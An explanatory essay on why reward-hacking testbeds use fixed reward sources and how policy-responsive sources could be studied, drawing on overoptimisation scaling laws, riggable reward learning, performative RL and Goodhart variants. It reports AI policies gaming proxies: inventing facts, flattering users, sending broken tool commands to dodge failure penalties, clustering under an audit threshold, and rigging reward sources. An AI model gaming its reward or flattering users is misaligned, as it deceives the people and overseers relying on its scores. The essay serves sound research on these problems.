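# Why testbeds with a known true reward lack reward sources that respond to the policy, and how to add them

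## Testbeds with a known true reward and what stays fixed in them

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on the measure it is trained on but does poorly at what its developers wanted. It happens in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a system by trial and error. The part of the system that learns is called the policy. It is usually a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs an action, or takes in a prompt and outputs an answer. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded attempts more likely.

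Developers can seldom compute what they care about. A company that wants its chatbot to be useful can't measure usefulness directly, so it trains on something it can measure, such as users' thumbs-up ratings or the output of a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. That imperfect score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quantity the developer wants to maximise. The reward source is the person, program or learned model that issues the scores or labels during training. Training on a proxy leads to the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it.

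In a deployed product, nobody can measure the true reward, so nobody can tell exactly when the proxy diverges from it. Researchers therefore build testbeds where they can compute the true reward but train the policy only on the proxy. They then score the policy on both and use the gap to measure reward hacking. In most of these testbeds, the reward source scores a given output the same way throughout training, whatever the policy does. Experimenters have often seen policies exploit flaws in such sources, but they have not reported a policy manipulating the source itself, as an employee might manipulate the manager who grades him. It is an open question whether the fixed source is the reason.

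### The gold-model design

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard language-model testbed to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the policy trains on the reward model's score. Measuring the true reward requires new human judgements for every point measured. Because the effects are small, each point needs many labels, which soon becomes too expensive.

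Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, called it the gold reward model, and treated its score as the true reward. They had a policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all of which approximated the gold model imperfectly.

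They then froze a proxy and optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against it. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They then scored the answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Optimising past that peak is called overoptimisation.

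To compare runs they needed a measure of how far optimisation had carried the policy. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the policy's distribution over answers differs from that of the policy it started as. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning fits

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how much true reward each unit of distance brings, and β sets how quickly that return decays as the policy moves away. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β moves the peak further out. The gain falls back to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so policies could be optimised further against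 larger proxies before the gold score began to fall.

For best-of-n sampling, the fit was R(d) = d(α − βd), with its own coefficients. This formula was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked at n = 60,000, which made it a true advance prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known defect near the origin, where it implies an infinite slope. Both formulas describe one setting well, but they were found by trying out candidates, not derived from first principles.

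The design is still in use four years later. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained its proxies on the preferences of a fixed gold reward model called AlpacaRM. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to establish how the achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data, which the original study had not settled. They found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed to the policy or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A policy that moves further than its data can support is exploiting the proxy's errors.

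The rise and fall also occurs with other kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer, and tracked a separate gold score on harder medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

The gold score does not always fall, though. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) defined the true reward as the average of two gold models and trained small policies against frozen proxies, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, yet the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute this to the penalty, and the gold score declined more in a run with a looser one. This is broadly consistent with the earlier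 result, because Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in nearly all their runs. Where they did vary it, its effect was much like that of stopping training early.

### Hand-written rewards

In the other common design, the experimenter writes a true reward function and a proxy, then trains the policy on the proxy. This needs no language model or rater. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses this design in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Of its nine proxies, some give the right considerations the wrong weights, some substitute a different quantity for the intended one, and one measures the right quantity over too small an area.

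In the traffic example, the policy controls a car merging onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true reward penalises long average commutes, and the similar-sounding proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. The highway traffic, which greatly outnumbers the cars on the ramp, then never has to brake, so average speed goes up. But the stopped car never reaches its destination, which makes the average commute much longer.

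The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies as the policies grew more capable. In four of those five, the drop came with a sudden switch in behaviour at some threshold of network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Most of the proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even for the trained policies.

### Three layers that can be fixed or moving

In a testbed with a "fixed reward", up to three things may stay fixed. The true reward defines success. The rater, a human or a stand-in program, judges the policy's outputs. The learned reward model imitates the rater and scores the outputs during training.

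In the gold-model design, a single network both defines the true reward and issues the labels, so the rater cannot be mistaken or misled about the true reward. All the error is in the learned proxy. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because real raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and their setting leaves out that source of error. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learning from human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball. The hand-written design has no rater and no learned model, just two formulas.

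Some experiments update the proxy reward during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a proxy reward model on grades from a stronger "expert" model. At fixed intervals, such as every few hundred training steps, the expert grades answers sampled from the latest policy, and the proxy is fine-tuned on the new grades before training continues. This is a form of iterated RLHF, for which Gao and colleagues had worked out a formula without running the experiment. The procedure updates the proxy each round but does not change the expert.

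Deployed systems differ from these testbeds at every layer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of paying users. Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into reward signals, updates the model and ships the result, as often as every five hours. No one has access to a true reward, so the company tracks stand-ins such as whether an edit survives in the user's code and whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up.

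| Design | True reward | Rater | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | Gold model or models, fixed | The same gold model or models, fixed | Trained once, then frozen |
| Pan and colleagues | Hand-written formula, fixed | None | None; the proxy is a second fixed formula |
| *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* | The expert model's judgement, fixed | Expert model, fixed | Retrained at intervals on the newest policy's answers |
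| Composer, as described by Jackson and colleagues | Unknown | Users, who may change | User responses converted to rewards under rules that engineers revise |

A reward source can be gameable without being policy-responsive. It is gameable if a policy can get it to score a bad output highly, and policy-responsive if it scores the same output differently because of what the policy did earlier. The average-speed formula in the traffic simulation is gameable but not policy-responsive, because it returns the same number for the same traffic however long the policy trains. Frozen reward models are gameable in the same way, as Wang and colleagues show with two proxies. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, towns and laws in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and policies trained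 on it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

Composer was trained with a reward source that responded to the policy. Cursor's engineers initially discarded training examples in which the model sent a broken command to a tool. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the model learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. When the engineers noticed, they began counting broken commands as failures, so the same output earned a different score because of what the policy had done. The change penalized the policy's behavior, which shows that a reward source can respond to a policy without being manipulated by it.

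The retrained proxy in the third row of the table is also policy-responsive, but its rater is not, and neither are the raters in the first row. Human users' standards can change, but a badly behaved model is not enough to show that they did. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would tap a heart on a reply, and a policy trained partly on those predictions. In a live comparison, the version that weighted the predictions most heavily collected 28% more hearts. Over-optimised versions also began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal and made the model markedly more flattering. The company began to withdraw it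 after three days, although its offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Users with a fixed liking for warmth and agreement would have produced the same results in both cases. Without a known true reward and a record of how the raters' standards moved, an outsider cannot tell whether those standards changed or stayed fixed.

### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures of measures into four kinds. In regressional Goodhart, picking the highest scores also picks errors that inflate the score, so the chosen options are worse than they look. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the person relying on the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal. In adversarial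 Goodhart, an agent whose aims differ from that person's breaks the link.

Regressional and extremal failure account for most of what the gold-model experiments show. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between α and the proxy's steeper slope as the regressional loss. Under simple assumptions about the noise, regressional error alone would slow the gold score's rise relative to the proxy's but never stop it. The gold score eventually falls, so there must be another cause. They attribute most of the β term to extremal failure, in which the policy writes answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. They expect causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their data.

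The remaining kind is adversarial, which they define more narrowly than Manheim and Garrabrant do, as the policy actively manipulating the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant also count cases in which someone rewards an agent for raising a metric and the agent's own efforts then spoil it. On a generous reading, that covers any reinforcement learning against a proxy, including the stopped car. Recent evidence for the narrower kind is thin. Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of answers with nearly equal gold scores and very different proxy scores, and sorted the differences into 25 candidate categories. Self-praise was rare, and no answer contained text addressed to the grader. The nearest thing to manipulation they found came from a separate experiment with a fixed audit rule, which applied to any answer that the training proxy scored higher than a second proxy did by more than a set threshold.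 The audit replaced the answer's proxy reward with its gold reward, and subtracted a fine if the proxy reward had exceeded the gold reward by more than a tolerance. A small surplus of training samples gathered just under the audit threshold, which they call a first sign of evasion.

Gao and colleagues say the adversarial kind is missing from these testbeds because the models are too weak to carry out such a strategy. Another possible reason, based on the table, is that in most of these designs nothing a policy does can change how its next answer is scored.

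## The view that a fixed reward source leaves nothing to manipulate

The simplest explanation for the missing adversarial cases is that the proxy in the gold-model design is frozen, which would rule them out however capable the policies were. The proxy gives a prompt x and an answer y the score f(x, y), and the policy controls only y. Training can make the policy more likely to give answers that f overrates, but it can't create new ones, because f already overrated the same answers before training began.

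In its strongest form, this view holds that manipulating a fixed reward source is impossible. Even a policy of unlimited ability, trained against f indefinitely, would just learn to write the answers that f scores highest. An employee can flatter or wear down the manager who grades him until the same work earns a better grade, but nothing the policy writes changes f. If this is right, policies will never manipulate the source in these testbeds, however strong the models become. Gao and colleagues attribute the absence of manipulation to weak models, which implies that it will eventually appear.

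Even if a fixed reward source leaves nothing to manipulate, a policy can still exploit flaws in how it scores behavior, as with the average-speed formula in the traffic simulation. Fixing the source only prevents the policy's actions from changing the scoring function.

### Influenceable and riggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalised the idea of a missing path in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. The learning process is a rule that takes the agent's history, the complete record of its actions and observations, and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. With a frozen reward model, the rule returns f whatever the history.

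A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on background facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't alter. In symbols, some fixed table P(R | μ) must satisfy

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

for every reward function R and history h, where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The left side is the probability that the learning process gives to R after history h. On the right, P(μ | h) is the agent's belief about which environment it is in, updated by Bayes' rule, and the table assigns reward functions to environments. If no such table exists, the process is influenceable.

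Before acting, the agent can work out the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change that average, and unriggable otherwise. In a riggable process, the agent can push towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

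In the running example, a child asks either its mother or its father which career to pursue, and the answer determines the child's reward function. One possible function gives a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, and the other gives a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor. Whether the child can influence the result depends on its prior beliefs about the parents.

Suppose the parents always agree, and are equally likely to favor banking or medicine. The process is then uninfluenceable, because the right career is a fact about the family and asking either parent reveals it.

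Suppose instead that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the expected reward function stays the same and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, as the family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" shows. When the mother says "banker", the child can't tell whether the father would say it too, but the process makes banking certain either way. The table would therefore have to assign this family banking with probability 1. By the same reasoning, the father's answer would require the table to assign this family medicine with probability 1. No table can do both, because in this family the career depends on which parent the child asks.

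The process becomes riggable if the child knows in advance that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so a child that maximises reward asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this is hardly learning, since the child picks its own reward function.

A riggable process can even lead an agent to sacrifice reward under every reward function it might end up with. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But the banker's reward function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's gives 0 and 1. Asking the mother is worse under both, and the child does it only to change which reward function applies. Armstrong and colleagues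 prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice under an unriggable process, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

Experimenters can test the fixed-source view by checking whether a policy consistently accepts a lower score under every version of the reward source it might face. No single fixed reward function can make that worthwhile, so such a policy must be gaining from a change of version.

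### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

Unriggability doesn't fully protect against manipulation, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black. If it plays white, its reward function gives 1 when white wins and 0 otherwise, and if it plays black, the rewards are reversed. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the colours. Each reward function has probability one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still does best to swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. An experimenter who checked only whether the policy had shifted the average reward function would miss this.

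Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions, and so the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of environments. The equivalent process can look very odd. For the child with four equally likely families, one version gives a family of two would-be bankers the reward function "one and a half times banker minus half of doctor". The formal property guarantees only that the agent can't move its target, which may still be one that nobody wanted.

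They tested the career problem with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The agent moves on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square north of its start and a stethoscope one square south, while the father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each move subtracts 0.1. Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and an agent that has asked neither parent gives each reward function half weight.

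For comparison, they trained a second agent with a counterfactual method that uses the mother's answer whatever the agent does. They treated her answer as the correct reward, so the grid is a small testbed with a known true reward. They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

| What the parents would say | Kind of process | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's reward |
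|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

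When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent wastes 0.4 walking to hear an answer that is already certain, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent counts a high reward for itself as long as it never asks. The reward it counts differs from the correct reward by 5 points because it avoids feedback, without deceiving or pressuring the parents.

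None of this required a sophisticated agent. The Q-learning agent had only 36 states, one for each combination of twelve squares and three beliefs about the reward.

### Credit for changing the source

The grid agents influenced their reward functions because their training rewarded them for it. Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy as the score its history receives under the reward function that this history determines. A visit to the mother therefore gains value from the 10 points that follow, just as a step towards the money does. The visit and the points occur within one episode, a single attempt at the task from start to finish, and reinforcement learning normally credits an action with later rewards in the same episode.

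A reward source can also change between training rounds, and training then usually gives the earlier round's answers no credit for the change. If a chatbot flatters a user early in a long conversation and gets a warmer rating at the end, training reinforces the flattery when the whole conversation is one episode. But if a week of flattering answers makes a team of raters more lenient the following week, the higher scores go to the following week's answers and don't reinforce the earlier ones that made the raters more lenient. If the raters have become more lenient towards flattering and blunt answers alike, the change doesn't favour flattery in the new round either.

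In the standard gold-model testbed, the policy writes one answer and gets one score, so there is no later step in which changing the reward source could raise its reward. If the experimenter retrained the proxy between rounds, the policy could affect the source, but ordinary training still wouldn't reward it for doing so. Composer's broken commands fit this description, because no part of the model's training rewarded it for prompting the engineers to change the scoring.

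The fixed-source view is therefore right that closing the path rules out this kind of manipulation. However, opening the path won't necessarily lead policies to manipulate their source. A policy may still change its source by accident, but training won't favour the behaviour that caused the change unless that behaviour gets credit for some of the later benefit.

### How credit crosses a boundary unnoticed

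Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked how reliably the boundary holds. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a learning algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like. An incentive to cause such a change is present if the change would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would come to exploit the change given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the learner actually exploits the change. A weak learner may fail to pursue an incentive that its training reveals, so the absence of pursuit in a single experiment doesn't establish that the incentive is hidden.

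To get around this, they built two tests so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive once it is revealed. In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variation from the other at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. A learner fails the test if it accepts a worse prediction now in return for an easier target later.

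The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. The experimenters set training to count only the immediate reward, so the agent should defect every time. If it cooperates more often than it defects, the next step's reward is somehow influencing its training.

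Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, while randomly varying settings such as the learning rate. Although the rewards and error measures stayed the same, large populations often failed the tests, especially when replacements were frequent.

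They traced the failures to two mechanisms. One is that selection operates over a longer time horizon than the learners it selects. A copy that has cooperated for several steps is receiving the benefits when copies are compared, so it survives. To isolate this effect, they replaced the selection step with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents cooperated again when the algorithm added up rewards over several steps, but not when it used only one step.

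The other mechanism is correlation between the agent's successive moves. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on its previous move, and that earlier move raises its current score. Plain Q-learning produced the effect with no population and no weight on future rewards. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent mostly repeats itself, so it usually scores −1/2 when it defects, having defected before, and 0 when it cooperates, having cooperated before. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

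Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner in that copy. It brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary learners, although with ten learners and a replacement at every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

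The remedy did not carry over to a larger simulation of a news recommender, in which a small neural network chose which type of article to show first. Showing a reader a topic raised their interest in it, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender learned to predict clicks sooner and more accurately, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

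The experimenters wrote the readers' reactions into the simulation, so we can learn little about real readers from the size of the shift. The comparison between training methods is more informative, because everything except the method stayed the same. A developer who tunes a system by keeping whichever version scores best may be unintentionally crediting it for changes between rounds. The 60% threshold also suggests that a path and a source of credit may not be enough when the learner is weak.

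### Policies that count their own effect

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) gave a general theory of the between-round case in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a). In their theory it is r_π(s, a), where π is the policy in use, so the same action in the same state can earn a different reward under a different policy. The probabilities of moving from one state to another may also depend on π.

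Let V(π′; π) be the total discounted reward that π′ would collect if the environment stayed as π had made it. A policy π is performatively stable if V(π; π) is at least V(π′; π) for every alternative π′, meaning that no other policy would earn more from the reward source as π has left it. It is performatively optimal if V(π; π) is at least V(π′; π′) for every π′, meaning that no other policy would earn more even after the source had responded to that policy.

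Mandal and colleagues show the difference with one state and two actions. If the policy plays action a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, where ε is a small positive number. Whenever θ is above zero, b has the higher reward, so a learner that treats the rewards as fixed moves entirely to b. Both actions then have a reward of 1/2, so the learner cannot gain by changing and the policy is stable. But the average reward per step is 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8. The optimal policy plays the lower-reward action a quarter of the time because this raises the reward for the other action.

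In this theory, r_π is what the designer wants, so the optimal policy is the goal and the stable policy is a compromise. In a testbed, r_π would be the proxy reward, so the stable policy would be preferable. A policy that is optimal for the proxy is optimised for its effect on the reward source as well as for its answers, which is the manipulation that a frozen model is supposed to prevent on the fixed-source view. A stable policy isn't optimised for that effect, but it can still exploit every error in the source it faces, so stability doesn't guarantee a high true reward.

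When developers retrain in rounds, each round optimises a new policy against the reward source that the previous policy left behind. If the policies settle, they settle on a stable one, meaning a policy that is optimal for the source it produces. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if rewards and transition probabilities never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the policy's behaviour, and if training includes a penalty that discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty must be strong relative to that multiple.

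Their proof covers environments with a limited number of states. Mandal and Radanović (2024) extended it to very large environments in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, with the additional assumption that rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features. They also bounded the distance between the stable policy and the optimal one.

A result in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, September 2026) removes most of these conditions. The learner draws a policy at random from a mixture for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The training method deploys a series of policies, raises the probability of actions that have led to more reward, and outputs an even mixture of them all. A mixture is globally stable if no single alternative policy would have scored better on average in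 the environments that the mixture's policies produced. The alternative gets no benefit from changes that it would have caused itself.

Local stability is a weaker condition, under which the alternative is evaluated only on the states that the deployed policies visit. Mandal proves that a version of the method reaches local stability without assumptions about how the environment responds, even if it changes in sudden jumps. Global stability requires the transition probabilities to stay within a distance ε_P of a fixed reference, and even then the guarantee allows an error of up to γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor.

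An example shows why the transitions matter. A policy must survive a chain of steps, and the environment always uses whichever of two sets of survival odds is worse for the current policy. In this environment, mixtures can come arbitrarily close to local stability, but every mixture stays a fixed distance from global stability.

Neither guarantee assumes anything about how the rewards respond. If the policy can change only its reward source and not the transitions, ε_P is zero and the remaining error vanishes. So in theory, training can reach a mixture that treats its reward sources as fixed, however erratically they react.

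Reaching the optimal policy takes a different kind of training. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), Chen and Huang present what they describe as the first polynomial-time method for reaching that policy to any desired precision. The method shifts the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs each version in the environment that forms in response to it, and compares the total rewards. Repeating this comparison many times shows which changes to the policy raise the reward once the environment has responded.

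The proof needs more assumptions than stability does. Rewards and transitions must respond to the policy gradually and smoothly, and every policy must visit every state with some minimum frequency. A bonus for random actions must also outweigh the environment's sensitivity to the policy. If the bonus is too small, the method still comes within a margin of the optimum, and that margin grows with the sensitivity. Chen and Huang report that the method beat repeated retraining in a small simulation. Neither that simulation nor any of the proofs involves a language model or a human rater.

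Their method and population-based training both compare policies after each has affected its own surroundings, and both favour the one with the higher score. A company would do much the same if it gave two versions of a chatbot to separate groups of users, waited until each group had adapted to its version, and kept the version with the better ratings. If both versions faced the same users, a version that had changed those users' standards would gain no advantage from it.

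## The view that weak policies, not fixed rewards, are the reason

Gao and colleagues think adversarial cases are missing because the models are too weak to use adversarial strategies, not because the proxy is frozen. They find it plausible that machine-learning systems will one day be capable of such strategies, and they warn that their scaling laws may then break down. They suggest studying adversarial Goodhart in later experiments, since it might come with phase changes that interrupt the trends they measured.

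### What policy size did to overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues looked only briefly at the effect of policy size. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from the optimisation. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimise substantially faster, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy score and gold score, which they interpret as the extent to which a policy exploits the proxy, was also almost the same. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

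They suggest a possible reason based on viewing RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy might then start with a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from, without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

Five times as many parameters therefore produced no extra exploitation, which is slight evidence against the idea that policy strength is what matters. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that testing two sizes provides limited evidence. Two sizes can't reveal a threshold, and Pan and colleagues found that a policy's behaviour may change suddenly at some network size after changing little below it. Gao and colleagues also say that both policies were too weak for adversarial strategies, so comparing them can't show what a strong enough policy would do. The gap between proxy and gold scores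 is also a poor way to detect such strategies, because it combines every kind of error the policy has found.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers three larger policies, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions. A weak verifier decided which of a rubric's criteria each answer met, and a separate reference panel also judged the answers. All three policies reached similar scores from the verifier, and the larger ones scored higher with the panel. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the verifier credited as training went on, and this share grew at a comparable rate at every size. The panel's consensus score peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one and step 400 for the largest, so the larger policies did not consistently overoptimise sooner.

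At least in this setting, larger models therefore also exploit a weak verifier, but exploitation does not increase noticeably with size between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Neither experiment looked for deliberate strategies, and parameter count is only a rough guide to whether a model could carry one out.

### What the policies were too weak to do

The capability explanation also depends on what counts as adversarial Goodhart. The original version involves two parties with competing goals. One party selects things by a metric. The other knows the metric and has an incentive to make the high-scoring things serve its own goal instead of the first party's. For example, a basketball scout who picks players by their stated height gives short players a reason to lie, even if the scout's rule never changes.

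Manheim and Garrabrant turned this idea into several small models, in which a regulator relies on a metric and an agent reacts to it. They call one of them Campbell's law, after the observation that a social indicator becomes more prone to corruption the more people base decisions on it. It consists of two equations:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

G_R is the regulator's goal, M_R is the regulator's metric, and X is whatever else that metric measures. G_A is the agent's goal. The agent chooses its own metric, M_A, after seeing the regulator's. Before the regulator acts, the agent keeps only the states of the world where M_A is high. The regulator then selects for high M_R among the states that remain.

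For example, suppose two states remain after the agent's selection. In the first, G_A is 3 and X is 2, and in the second, G_A is −3 and X is −2, so M_A is 6 in both. If G_R is zero in both, M_R is 2 in the first and −2 in the second. The regulator therefore picks the first, the one the agent wanted.

The agent's metric would have been useless without the regulator. If X averages zero and is independent of G_A, then M_A has no correlation with G_A over the full set of states. (Manheim and Garrabrant state this for a normally distributed X with any mean, but it holds only when the mean is zero.) The regulator's preference for high X creates the correlation, and the agent never changes the regulator's formula.

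Their other models concern incentives. They call these cobra effects, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Here the regulator changes what the agent wants:

G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect, an incentive changes the agent's goal, and the agent then finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed to be constant. For example, people offered a bounty for cobras can breed them, which works only while the authorities keep paying the same bounty. In a non-causal cobra effect, the incentive also changes the agent's goal, but the agent only selects hard for the metric, which produces extremal failures or makes regressional ones worse.

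If a policy has no goals before training, G_A0 is zero and the equation reduces to G_AR = M_R, so the policy pursues only the proxy reward. By this definition, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured is already a non-causal cobra effect, and a policy with 1.2 billion parameters was strong enough to produce it.

Gao and colleagues' own narrower definition, in which the policy "actively manipulates the proxy", probably refers to a deliberate strategy against the proxy as it stands. If they meant that the policy alters the proxy, they wouldn't need to appeal to weak models, because a frozen proxy already rules that out. They expect manipulation to disrupt the scaling laws they fitted to frozen proxies, which makes sense only if a policy can manipulate a frozen proxy. They also cite a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on trained models that might pursue goals of their own.

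| Version | What the agent does | What it needs | Possible with a frozen proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell's law | Makes high-scoring options serve its own goal | A separate goal and knowledge of the metric | Yes |
| Normal cobra effect | Changes an overlooked cause of the score | A way to reach that cause | Yes |
| Non-causal cobra effect | Selects hard for a high score | An incentive to score well | Yes, as in ordinary overoptimisation |
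| Altering the source | Makes the source score the same output differently | A path to the source, and credit for using it if training is to favour it | No |

A frozen reward source therefore rules out only the last row. Gao and colleagues seem to mean something closest to Campbell's law, which requires the policy to have a goal other than a high proxy score, so capability alone is not enough.

Experimenters can give a policy the aim of attacking a reward model by training it to do so. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) did this with policies that started from an 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward models they attacked had 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The paper compared this method with others, including ordinary overoptimisation, which was run for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The comparison therefore distinguishes a policy trained to attack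 from one trained for too long, although both produce answers that a reward model overrates.

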